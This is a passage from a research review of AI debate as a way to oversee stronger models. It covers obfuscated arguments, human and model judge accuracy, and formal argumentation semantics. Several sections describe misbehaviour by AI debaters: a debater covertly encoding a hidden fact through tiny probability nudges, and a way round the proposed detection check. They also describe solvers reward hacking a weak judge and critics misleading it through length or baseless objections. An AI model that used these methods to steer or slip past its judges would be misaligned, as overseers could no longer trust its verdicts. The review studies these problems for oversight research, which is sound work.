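A fragile argument takes no less work to check than before. If the liar splits the 1,024 bolts in half ten times, ρ is only 2 at each split, which a reasonable limit would allow. But Bob reaches the cracked bolt in only one debate out of 1,024. Catching the liar with 95 percent confidence would take about 3,000 debates, so inspecting every bolt would be quicker. The researchers suggest that a protocol might get past their black-box lower bound by using Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice. Barnes had similarly hoped that a protocol might recognise when the debaters understand an argument well enough to find any flaw in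 it.

### Winning honestly with another purpose

These protocols are meant to make the verdict correct. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, published in September 2026, examines what else a debater can do while winning. In its example, a debater has to show that a bridge is unsafe, which is true, but also wants to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage. There are many ways to show that the bridge is unsafe, so the debater can choose evidence that points to maintenance. The opponent has little reason to object, because its reward depends only on whether the bridge is unsafe.

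The theorems cover a narrower case than this example, the doubly-efficient protocol for uncertain judgments. This protocol has to allow small deviations in the probabilities Alice states, because honest estimates vary too. Alice can therefore nudge every probability slightly up if some hidden fact is true and slightly down if it is false. In the most favourable case, a nudge of up to about 0.04 percentage points changes her chance of winning by less than 1.5 percentage points. No single step reveals the fact, but with nudges of that size, the transcript would reveal a substantial part of the answer after some millions of steps, just as repeated tosses reveal a biased coin.

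An appendix gives an example with no false statements. A program has to find any one marked item in a long list, and it searches one half slightly more often when the hidden fact is true. Every item it reports is marked, but the half an item comes from gives some evidence about the hidden fact.

The researchers measure how much the judge could learn about the hidden fact, not whether the judge comes to believe something false. They mention a version in which the debater steers the judge's beliefs towards a chosen target, but only in a footnote, and they prove nothing about it. They do prove that a debater still has room to communicate something else when the verdict is correct. Their motivation for the work is that true evidence can mislead a judge.

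The remedy lets Bob object when Alice drifts in one direction over many recent steps, even if no single step is far enough off to challenge. An unbiased Alice defending a true claim still wins at least 60 percent of the time, while an Alice whose nudges are large enough for the check to catch wins less than 1 percent of the time. The check has to cover at least 256 steps to catch the nudges described above, and four times as many to catch nudges half that size. It also gives the judge more work, and a debater who varied the direction of its nudges in a pattern might still escape, since the check looks for a consistent lean.

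### What argumentation researchers had anticipated

Research on strategic argumentation did not anticipate obfuscated arguments, though it came close in places. In the games that Maher and Governatori's group studied, a player may struggle to choose which arguments to put forward, but once the arguments are in the common pool, a program can work out the verdict quickly. With an obfuscated argument, the verdict can't be worked out even after all 1,024 claims about the bolts have been put forward, because the attack that would defeat the argument exists but nobody can state it.

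That description fits abstract frameworks better than models in which arguments are built from logical formulas. Hirsch and Gorogiannis showed that in those models, working out which claims survive can be very hard even when every premise is known. Grossi and van der Hoek also considered players who don't know which arguments attack which. The field had therefore studied how hard problems are for a reasoner and how uncertain players behave, but none of this work considered a player who deliberately makes an argument hard to refute.

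Under Dung's theory, if neither the honest debater's vibration reading nor the liar's list of bolts is the stronger argument, the grounded extension contains neither. This fairly describes what the judge is entitled to believe, but it is a poor outcome for training. Barnes told Filan that she worried as much about a liar who could force a draw as about one who could win, because debates that always end in draws are useless.

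Selective truthfulness is more familiar, since players in formal games routinely withhold true arguments, but they do it to change which arguments the judge accepts. In the maintenance example, the verdict is right and the harm lies outside it, so scoring players only by what the judge accepts would not reveal the harm. The question that Barnes and Christiano added to each round, to stop true claims from adding up to a false impression, protects the verdict but not beliefs about matters outside the debate.

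Prakken's relevance rule would help a little. Once the evidence has shown that the bridge is unsafe, a further point about maintenance couldn't change who is winning, so the debater would have to leave it out. The debater could still present maintenance records first, when they would be relevant. The rule does nothing against obfuscation, because every bolt matters to the claim that all of them are sound.

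The burden of proof matters more, since every protocol has to assign it. Under the 2019 rules, a critic who alleged a flaw had to find it. Under prover-estimator debate and its successor, Alice loses unless she can offer an argument that still holds if a few of its steps are wrong. This resembles the burden of persuasion in a court, and it suits a debater who argues that a bridge is safe. But if she argues that the bridge should close, the same burden could keep a dangerous bridge open when the only proof of the danger is long and fragile.

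A court would also let the judge shift the burden of proof during the case, as in Prakken's model of adjudication. In the RSA-2048 debate, the judge could reasonably require the critic to point to a mistake in the short proof, but not require the honest debater to name a factor. This requires the judge to know how easy a flaw would be to find. In the physics debates, the debaters could estimate this because they had solved many similar problems, but they had no way to convey that sense to the judge.

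## How accurately judges decide AI debates

The protocols against obfuscated arguments all end with a judge deciding a small dispute, and their guarantees fail if the judge is often wrong. To measure how often judges are wrong, researchers run debates on questions whose answers they know and count how many the judge gets right. Results since 2018 range from large gains in accuracy to none. Much of the variation depends on whether the judge could see the material the debaters were arguing about.

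### Digits and short stories

In 2018, Irving and colleagues tested debate with images of handwritten digits rather than text. The judge was a program trained to recognise a digit from six randomly chosen pixels, and it was right 59.4 percent of the time. Two debaters, also programs, could see the whole image. One named the correct digit and the other a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels until the judge had six. The honest debater won on 88.9 percent of the images, even though the dishonest debater could try all nine wrong digits and needed only one of them to succeed. With four pixels, the judge was right 48.2 percent of the time on random pixels, and the honest debater won on 85.2 percent of the images.

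Making the liar name a digit in advance helped the honest debater a great deal. Without that rule, any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, and the honest debater won only 74.4 percent of the six-pixel games. Most successful lies were claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. Debaters could reveal only pixels with ink, so the honest one couldn't point to a blank spot where an 8 would have had a line.

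Early tests with people were less encouraging. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to read short stories, mostly science fiction of about 5,000 words, and argue for a right or wrong answer to a question about each story. Each argument came with up to three quotations from the story, and writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer. The judges were 194 crowd workers, who had 90 seconds with the story and the arguments. They did best when they saw the quotations without the arguments, and worst when they had only the story. A quarter of the judges who answered a later survey said they mistrusted the arguments.

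The writers had not replied to each other, which might have been the problem, so the same group added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). One question was about an alien ship that had captured some people. The right answer was that the ship wanted to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one was that it wanted to deliver them to bounty hunters instead. The writer defending the wrong answer pointed out that the masters wanted undamaged captives, as bounty hunters would. The counter-argument was that the story never mentions bounty hunters.

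Sixteen judges, picked from a larger group for doing well in a trial, had five minutes per question. They were right 74.8 percent of the time with quotations alone and 72.2 percent when arguments and counter-arguments were added, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers then changed the scoring so that judges were better off abstaining unless they were at least 75 percent sure. Judges abstained more often, but the arguments still made no reliable difference.

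### Hiding the story

Bowman's group at New York University next made the judge more dependent on the debaters. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the judge couldn't open the story and saw only the passages that the debaters quoted. Michael explained the design in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*. The debaters could use certified quotations, so the judge knew that the words came from the story. Many of the debaters were from the university's debating team.

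Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. The expert defends the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who guessed or always believed the expert would be right 50 percent of the time. Consultancy represents ordinary training on human ratings, where nobody argues against the answer.

Debate gave significantly more accurate verdicts than consultancy, and judges needed less text to reach them. When skilled people argued instead of AI systems, judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) note in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that many of the wrong verdicts in the human consultancies came about because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. A consultant can leave out a damaging passage, but in a debate an opponent who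 has read the same story can quote it.

Akbir Khan and others repeated the hidden-story experiment in 2024 with language models as debaters, which they made more persuasive without retraining. Both human and model judges benefited from debate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) note in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that the advantage over consultancy grew as the debaters became more skilled, but that it was unclear whether this continued among models at the level of GPT-4. They add that the model judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90 percent of the time, which made consultancy easy to beat.

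Zachary Kenton and others then tested weak models as judges of stronger ones on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, programming and logic. They found similar gains from debate on questions about stories the judge could not read. But when the judge could see the whole problem, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy and did not consistently beat a judge who answered alone.

Arnesen and colleagues tested whether training debaters to win makes judges more accurate. They trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, by having it debate copies of itself before a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo, which could not see the stories under debate. The judge's confidence served as the reward. They first retrained the judge on human verdicts, because the original model had agreed with consultants 72 percent of the time. After training, the debaters won more often, and the judge's accuracy rose by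 4 percentage points on 433 test questions, although nobody had told the debaters which answers were right. Training consultants produced no such gain.

They also tried stronger versions of consultancy, which help to show where debate's advantage comes from.

| What the judge read | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| One consultant, defending the right answer half the time | 68% |
| Two consultants on opposite sides, scored separately and averaged | 72% |
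| The same two consultants' speeches side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from judges hearing both sides. The last two rows differ by 2 points, the combined effect of letting debaters answer each other and training them against an opponent. Judges were as accurate after one-turn debates, which left no room for rebuttal, as after two-turn debates. Irving and colleagues had expected most of the benefit to come from refutation.

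Opposition seems to have mattered more during training. Trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as they had before training. Trained consultants appeared to quote less, and nearly all the quotations in their second speeches repeated ones from their first. The debaters' success also carried over to a different judge, an untrained GPT-4o, much better than the consultants' did, probably because the consultants had learned tricks that worked on one particular judge.

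### Missing information and missing ability

Hiding a story from the judge is an easy way to create a knowledge gap between the judge and the debaters, but it makes the results hard to interpret. Suppose the question is whether a bridge is safe, and only the debaters have seen the inspection report. When the honest debater quotes the line about a cracked bolt, the judge learns about the crack. The debate has worked like a search engine, except that each debater has an opponent to stop them from leaving things out.

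Suppose instead that the judge has the whole report but can't follow its stress calculations. An honest debater might point out that one of the loads is in the wrong units, an error the judge can check but would not have found alone. Irving and colleagues hoped this kind of help would let a weak judge settle questions beyond its own ability. An experiment that hides a story from the judge can't show that debate provides this help.

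The digit test has the same limitation, since the judge only needed more informative pixels, and so do the gains that Michael, Khan and Arnesen reported. Parrish and colleagues' results fit this explanation too, because quotations helped people who were short of time but arguments about the quotations didn't. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, judges saw the whole question and did worse with debate than with cooperation. The paper describes missing information as a poor proxy for missing ability. A judge who knows the subject can still be fooled by a sophisticated lie.

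Supervisors don't have time to read everything an AI agent did over several days, so a debate that pointed them to the one suspicious command would be valuable. But if the agent's fault lies in a subtle step of its reasoning, seeing that step may not be enough for them to recognize the fault.

### People who start out wrong

The largest recent study with human judges is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, from October 2026. The debates covered subjects unfamiliar to most people and involved no hidden document. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten developments in science and technology, such as mirror-image molecules and nuclear fusion. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements for three rounds, with a limit of 100 words a turn. The five experiments had 507 participants, 92 of whom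 each judged one debate and then answered the question it was about.

A judge who gives the right answer after a debate may have known it already. Other researchers usually allow for this by having judges answer without a debate in a separate test. Here the researchers questioned each person before the debate. They first asked about the general topic, for example whether anyone had built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound, and kept the numbers of people with right and wrong general beliefs roughly equal. They then asked which of two specific statements was true, and how confident the person was. In the aviation example, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that the government had paid for research and given up because such flights weren't viable. Both copies of Claude wrote their first-round arguments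 without seeing the other's. One argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist," while the other cited Concorde's commercial service.

Because each person answered before and after, the researchers could count how many had changed their minds in each direction. Their percentages correspond to these numbers of people:

| | Judges | Right beforehand | Wrong, then corrected | Right, then misled | Right afterwards |
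|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 38 | 19 | 4 | 53 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 41 | 16 | 18 | 39 |

After a debate, about a third of the people who had been wrong switched to the right answer, and about a tenth of those who had been right abandoned it. Consultancy misled slightly more people than it corrected. It also raised their average confidence from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 after debates.

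The improvement is statistically significant, but a final accuracy of 57.6 percent is unimpressive for a choice between two statements. With 92 judges, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so people who had read a debate may have done no better than chance. Their accuracy started below 50 percent partly because the researchers made the false statements plausible and recruited many people with false general beliefs. Those people went from 20 to 44 percent correct, and the others from 62 to 70 percent.

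The researchers also tested whether a correction spreads to related beliefs. After reading a debate, 89 other people answered a different question on the same general topic. Their accuracy was 50.6 percent before the debate and 58.4 percent after, a difference that could be due to chance.

Judges' confidence after the debate helped indicate whether their verdicts were right. In a larger pool that included people from the group experiments, verdicts given with at least 85 percent confidence were right three-quarters of the time, though only 28 percent of verdicts met that threshold. A supervisor could use such a threshold to decide which verdicts to train on, but would have to discard most of them.

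These results are stronger evidence that debate informs judges than that it helps them check difficult reasoning. The disputed statements were facts about the world, and the researchers describe the task as structurally simple. A judge who had never heard of Concorde learned about it from the debate and had to decide whether to believe what the debaters said, without certified quotations. No outside experts checked the statements. The researchers also assigned the debaters fixed positions, and a debater free to choose the most convincing falsehood might mislead more people.

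### Votes and discussions

Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018 that a majority of several judges might be better than one. The October researchers tested this by sorting people into 72 groups of three, each made up of people who had read the same debate, and taking each group's majority verdict. The groups were right 43.1 percent of the time before the debate and 62.5 percent after it. Weighting votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8 and 65.3 percent. The researchers formed the groups from answers they had already collected, some of them from the 92 judges above, so the voting results don't independently confirm the main one.

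Discussing a debate did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. People who read a debate, gave a verdict, and then discussed it online in small groups were 63.0 percent accurate before the discussion and 62.2 percent after it, while their average confidence rose by about five points. People who discussed the debate with two language models went from 54.3 to 57.1 percent accuracy, which was not a significant gain.

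Discussion can make panels of model judges less accurate. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, researchers instructed some copies to hold a false general belief and others a true one. A judge that was alone in having the right answer gave it up 25.8 percent of the time, while a judge that was alone in having the wrong answer corrected it 17.7 percent of the time. When the panel had to agree on an answer, its accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 percent.

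More varied panels did better. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven judges from different models, each with a different invented background, from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. The researchers changed both the models and the backgrounds, so they can't tell which helped. Simply enlarging a panel from three judges to seven made no significant difference.

### Why the model judges gained less

According to the study's title, weaker AI models don't correct their judgments through debate, but the results are more mixed. These are the scores of six model judges that the researchers had not given any beliefs:

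| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma, a much smaller model, were statistically significant. The training data for most of the models probably included the relevant facts, so a debate could add little, but a clever false argument could turn many of their correct answers into wrong ones. People started at 41 percent accuracy, so the comparison between people and models is partly a comparison between judges who lacked the facts and judges who had them.

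To give the model judges something to learn, the researchers instructed them to believe the false general statement. After debates, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 3.5 to 20.2 percent correct, while Claude Sonnet 4 went from 13.1 to 8.1 percent. But the instructions told each model both to answer from its assigned point of view and to change its mind if it heard strong enough reasons. The researchers concede that how each model handled this conflict may explain some of the results. It is doubtful that a model told to believe something false can stand in for a person who does believe it.

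The researchers suggest that debate works best when the gap in ability between judge and debaters is moderate. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close in ability to Claude Opus 4.5 to benefit from debate, and Gemma may have been too weak to evaluate Opus's arguments. Kenton and others saw a similar pattern in 2024. But human judges, for whom the gap was presumably widest, gained the most, and the researchers did not vary the gap directly.

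### Judges who can see the whole problem

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests debate without hidden text. The judge sees a problem and an answer proposed by a stronger model, and must decide whether the answer is correct. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require working out a rule from a few example grids and applying it to a new one. In debate, a copy of the stronger model acts as critic and is free to agree or disagree with the answer. In the consultancy used for comparison, the stronger model defends its answer without a critic. No model has to argue for something it thinks is false, which makes this consultancy harder to beat than the one in the hidden-story experiments.

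The researchers scored judges by averaging their accuracy on correct answers and their accuracy on incorrect ones, so a judge who approved everything would score badly. They also checked how often judges who reached the right verdict had worked through the problem themselves.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Problems the judge can solve alone | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge worked it through: consultancy, then debate |
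|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 65% | 14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 13% | 14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 29% | 15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 59% | 1.4 points | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 52% | −0.2 points | 67%, 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairs. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the first pair was 7.3 points. In each of the three, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

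The gain came mainly from judges approving fewer wrong answers. On the programming tasks, a critic could give an input that made the program fail, and on the puzzles it could point to an example grid that the proposed rule didn't reproduce. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight, but it could check the grid the critic pointed to. These results are stronger evidence that debate can help a judge check work it couldn't have done itself than the experiments with hidden stories are.

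The critics' task was easy in one respect, because they had not been trained to win and had no incentive to lie. In the successful pairs, judges came within three percentage points of the critics' accuracy. A supervisor could therefore have done about as well by adopting the critic's opinion directly, provided the critic was honest. As in Arnesen and colleagues' experiment, rebuttals added nothing, and judges gave the same verdict with or without them at least 94 percent of the time.

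With only five pairs, it's hard to say what determines whether debate helps. In their May 2026 paper, the researchers say that the critic's advantage over the judge predicts it and the judge's general ability doesn't. In a post they rewrote in June, adding mathematics problems, they say that debate helps when the judge is above a threshold of capability (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026, *When does debate help a weak judge?*). Both explanations fit the three programming pairs, where only the strongest judge benefited.

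### Training against a judge

None of the models in that experiment had trained against the judge, so they had no chance to learn its weak spots. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model against a judge on competition-style mathematics problems. A model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted the problems, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each final answer was right. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself and stayed fixed during training. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure results.

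In the comparison condition, the solver was trained only to get the judge's approval. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy eventually fell, because it was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge would accept, a problem known as reward hacking. In the debate condition, the same model also played a critic, whose reward went up when the solver's went down, and the judge stayed reliable for much longer.

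The best accuracy on unseen problems was 74.7 percent with debate and 72.6 percent without it. A solver trained on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed a little under half the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider stable accuracy more important than the two extra points, because a developer without correct answers to test against wouldn't know when accuracy had peaked and training ought to stop. Some of that stability may come from other changes they made for debate, which were cutting the learning rate to a quarter and training the solver on only about half of each batch. Those changes would not obviously explain the higher peak.

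When they made the judge even weaker, the solver learned to fool it sooner, but adding a round in which the solver answered the critic made up for this. Extra rounds may therefore help more in training than in a single verdict. Other recent evidence is mixed. Kenton and colleagues describe experiments by Gould and others in which a critic improved accuracy but optimising the critic added little. When Wells and others trained debaters on easier mathematics problems, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with baseless criticisms.

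Kenton and colleagues had the same problem before they limited how much the critic could write. The judge was impressed by length, so the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was right. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this. The researchers think a critic will learn to fool the judge unless something restrains it. They regard the limits as a stopgap, since a critic that has found a subtle error may need more than 150 words to explain it.

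## Whether formal argument theory fits and helps real judges

Google DeepMind's researchers capped the length of their critic's comments because long ones impressed the judge. Under Dung's theory, length makes no difference because the verdict depends only on which arguments attack which. That is a reason to consult the theory when judging an AI debate, or even to have a program apply it. But the theory describes who ought to win, which is of limited help if judges decide differently, and a program can't apply it until someone has turned the debate into a graph of arguments and attacks.

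### Objections that leave a mark

In Dung's theory, an argument recovers completely from an attack once an undisputed argument defeats the attacking one. Researchers call this reinstatement. In the bridge dispute, an undisputed register reinstates the case for the bridge.

Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, tested whether people regain confidence in a conclusion when the objection to it is rebutted. They approached 20 people in offices, shopping malls and open spaces in Dubai and gave them short arguments to read. One argument was that Alex's car will halt because its battery isn't working. The objection was that the battery works because someone changed it today, and the reply was that nobody changed it because the garage was closed. Participants rated the conclusion from 1 (certainly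 false) to 7 (certainly true). Across six sets of arguments, the average rating was 5.9 for the argument alone, 4.0 with the objection, and 5.2 with both the objection and the reply, so the reply restored 1.2 of the 1.9 points lost to the objection.

If judges of AI debates behave like this, an objection lowers their confidence in an honest debater's case even after the debater answers it. Training that rewards debaters according to the judge's confidence would then slightly reward a dishonest critic for every baseless objection. Rahwan and colleagues similarly advised designers of persuasive programs that a program arguing with a person may do better to avoid topics that would reveal an objection, even if it has a good answer. A debater trained on human verdicts could also learn to avoid such topics, and the judge would then depend on the opponent to raise the objection.

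Graded semantics, which give each argument a strength between 0 and 1 instead of accepting or rejecting it, come closer to these ratings. A common one is QuAD (quantitative argumentation debate). Suppose every argument starts at 0.5. An argument that nobody attacks stays there, and a single attack of strength 0.5 halves it to 0.25. If a reply then halves the attacker's strength, the original argument regains half of what it lost and ends at 0.375.

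Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen (2021), in *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, also found incomplete recovery when they repeated the 20-person Dubai study online with 390 volunteers, of whom 309 finished. In the first of their three experiments, the average rating was 5.61 for the argument alone and 5.21 after the objection and the reply.

The other two experiments tested possible causes of the penalty. Rahwan and colleagues had suggested that participants can think of objections themselves but set them aside for the sake of the experiment until the experimenter raises one. If so, showing the whole exchange at once, as the second experiment did, should have removed the penalty, but the average rating was 5.12, no better than before. In the third experiment, people first read the general rules behind the arguments, such as that a car's battery works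 if someone changed it the same day. This raised their ratings at both stages, but the gap between them remained.

Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues thought some participants might have had a different graph in mind. "Someone changed the battery" and "nobody changed the battery" contradict each other, so a reader could take each as an attack on the other instead of letting the later one win. On that reading, Dung's theory also gives the car argument weaker support, so the cautious participants were following the theory correctly. They raised the same objection to a 2015 study by Rosenfeld and Kraus, whose participants did not judge arguments as a semantics with both attacks and supports predicted. In one exchange from that study, one speaker called buying an SUV the right choice and the other said they couldn't afford it. Rosenfeld and Kraus recorded an attack in one direction only, but a listener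 could hear a disagreement about whether to buy the car, with each statement attacking the other.

For the judge of an AI debate, this ambiguity may matter more than the size of the penalty. Two judges can hear the same exchange, reason without error, and reach different verdicts because they disagree about whether the reply defeated the objection or only contradicted it.

### Judges who follow different rules

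Judges can also agree on the argument graph but disagree about which arguments to accept. Rahwan and colleagues examined a case where grounded and preferred semantics give different results. The first argument is that Cody can't escape by flying, because Cody doesn't fly. The objection is that Cody is a bird and therefore flies. One reply is that Cody is a rabbit, and another is that Cody is a cat. The replies can't both be right, but either one defeats the claim that Cody is a bird. Grounded semantics accepts none of these arguments, because the two replies attack each other and neither is stronger. Preferred semantics accepts the first argument, because it holds whichever reply is right.

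In this second study, 47 people rated either arguments of this kind or simpler ones with one reply. Their confidence recovered equally well in both groups, and it made no difference whether they thought one of the conflicting replies was better. Rahwan and colleagues concluded that preferred semantics describes people better than grounded semantics.

This result should worry anyone designing a debate. The arguments about Cody were not attributed to speakers, but a dishonest debater could offer both replies himself, and a judge who reasoned like these participants might give him full credit. A record of each debater's commitments would reveal the contradiction, since Cody cannot be both a rabbit and a cat.

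The later *Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks* (Cramer and Guillaume, 2019) complicated the earlier findings. Participants judged arguments in twelve frameworks, each with three to eight arguments and all set in one fictional scenario. They saw the arguments in words beside a diagram of which arguments attacked which. Grounded semantics and the newer CF2 semantics predicted their judgments best, ahead of preferred semantics.

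CF2 differs from the others when arguments attack each other in a ring. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carol all vouch for the inspector's certificate, but Ann calls Ben a liar, Ben calls Carol a liar, and Carol calls Ann a liar. Neither grounded nor preferred semantics accepts any of them. Ann, for example, needs Ben's help against Carol, but she has attacked Ben. The doubt about the certificate remains unanswered, so the case for the bridge fails. CF2 lets the judge believe any one of the three. Whichever witness the judge believes vouches for the certificate, so the case for the bridge succeeds.

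Cramer and Guillaume found that some of their participants used a simpler strategy, which grounded semantics predicts very well. *SCF2* (2019), a paper proposing a refinement of CF2, gives figures for 27 other participants who answered consistently but did not follow the grounded pattern. On 11 of the 12 frameworks, most of them agreed with CF2. On the twelfth, which contained a ring of six arguments, only a third did. An earlier experiment by Cramer and Guillaume also favoured CF2 over preferred semantics, but that evidence came from arguments on a single theme.

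Someone running AI debates could tell judges which rule to apply, much as a court tells a jury what standard of proof to use. Without that instruction, a cautious judge and a bolder one will sometimes give opposite verdicts on a debate they understand the same way, so the debaters' reward will depend on which judge they get.

### What judges bring with them

An argumentation framework contains only the arguments someone put into it, but judges also draw on what they already know. In *Formal Arguments, Preferences, and Natural Language Interfaces to Humans*, Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren (2014) wrote formal arguments out in plain English and found that people's evaluations agreed with the theory's in most cases. In *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation* (2017), Polberg and Hunter attributed the exceptions to participants' personal knowledge, which also affected decisions in their own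 study. They accepted that reinstatement occurs but thought there was too little evidence that semantics would work for persuading people in more complex settings.

In 2018, Irving and colleagues had the same worry about judges' prior beliefs. But personal knowledge also protects a judge. A judge who has worked in the clerk's office and knows that the register is full of copying errors will discount an argument that relies on it, even if neither debater mentions the errors. A program applying grounded semantics would accept the register because nobody attacked it.

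It is therefore hard to say which is wrong when people's judgments differ from what the theory recommends. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues pointed out that people reason badly about probability, but nobody thinks this refutes probability theory. They thought that a theory of good argument should use concepts people find natural, so that it isn't too difficult to follow, but needn't match what people do. That is sensible for a theorist, but a designer of AI debate has to consider both the theory and what people do, because the debaters will adapt to the judge's habits whatever the theory recommends.

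### Language models against a formal ranking

Most AI debate experiments now use language models as judges. Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, tested whether four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, weigh arguments as QuAD does. They used the three acts of *Twelve Angry Men*, a play about a jury, and 19 debates from the website DebatePedia, for which earlier researchers had marked which arguments supported or attacked others. The models saw only a numbered list of arguments in the order they came up, and had to rank them from strongest to weakest.

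A rank correlation of 1 means perfect agreement with QuAD's ranking, and 0 means no relation. With a simple instruction, the models averaged 0.11 on both sets of debates. They did best when the researchers showed them three worked examples and had them reason step by step, but still averaged only 0.46 on DebatePedia and 0.35 on the play. The models did worse on longer debates, with a best average of 0.33 in the act with 39 arguments and 0.43 in the act with 11.

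Superficial features of the text affected the rankings. When Sanayei and colleagues shuffled the arguments but left every attack and support intact, the correlation for Llama 3, prompted with the three worked examples, fell from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play. With the simple instruction, the models agreed with QuAD much more on the shortest quarter of the arguments (0.42) than on the second-longest quarter (0.11). The worked examples removed most of this difference.

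Larger versions of Llama did better than smaller ones, so today's models would probably score higher. But a low score doesn't always mean poor judgment. Sanayei and colleagues gave every argument the same starting strength, 0.5, so QuAD's ranking doesn't reflect how good each argument is. It places a bad claim that nobody answered above a sound one that drew a single weak objection, and a judge who ranked the sound claim higher would lose marks.

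Sanayei and colleagues chose QuAD partly because earlier work had found that its principles are close to human judgment. In that work, Vesic and others (2022) reported that people follow the principles more closely when they see a diagram of the arguments. If the same is true of debates, a diagram of who has answered what would be a simple way to help a human judge, since judges in OpenAI's early experiments lost track of this.

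### Letting a program do the weighing

A more ambitious approach takes the final decision away from the judge. Gabriel Freedman, Francesca Toni and others published one version in 2025, called argumentative language models, or ArgLLM. A language model writes an argument for a claim and an argument against it, and can then do the same for each of those arguments. It also scores the strength of each argument. A separate program combines these into a final score for the claim and labels the claim true if that score is 0.5 or above.

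Suppose the claim that the bridge is safe starts at 0.5. The model scores the inspection 0.8 as a reason in favour and the missing certificate 0.6 as a reason against. Under the usual rule, the difference of 0.2 moves the claim a fifth of the way from 0.5 to 1, so it ends at 0.6 and counts as true. If the model had scored the missing certificate 0.9, the claim would have ended at 0.45 and counted as false. The method's main attraction is that anyone can see which score decided the result and dispute it, although the scores are still a language model's judgments.

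Han and colleagues tested ArgLLM and several rivals on 2,186 yes-or-no questions about real debates from six collections. The questions included whether a reply changed someone's mind in an online discussion, which side won over more of a live audience, and whether the petitioner won in the US Supreme Court. Their main language model was DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They also used a decision model, which returns a probability for each possible answer rather than text.

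| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Ask the language model directly | 74.4% |
| Take the majority of five of its answers | 76.4% |
| Ask the decision model directly | 77.0% |
| ArgLLM, best result | 65.7% |
| Han and colleagues' method | 78.4% |
| Han and colleagues' method, with the claim starting at 0.5 | 74.8% |
| Language model decides after reading the graph and scores | 75.1% |

ArgLLM did nearly nine points worse than asking the model directly. Han and colleagues' own method writes arguments from the point of view of each person who took part in the debate, and scores the quality of an argument separately from its bearing on the claim. It also starts the claim at the decision model's estimate instead of 0.5, and much of its success comes from that estimate. The graph added only 1.4 points to the decision model's own score. When the decision model was at least 80 percent confident, the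 graph corrected 25 errors and introduced 33.

The formal calculation was still about three points more accurate than a language model that judged the case directly from the same arguments, scores and starting estimate. This is some support for letting a program apply the rules once the graph exists.

These figures measure how well each method predicts which side an audience will prefer, and that side may be wrong. Han and colleagues ran tests closer to supervision, in which a language model judged whether factual claims were true using passages retrieved from the web. Where two passages conflicted, the more credible one attacked the other, and a program computed the grounded extension. One question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole in a man's oesophagus. A headline said it had, but the article said he tore it by vomiting. A decision model gave the article's text a credibility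 of 0.62 and the headline 0.40, so the text defeated the headline. The language model then answered correctly, having got the question wrong without this help.

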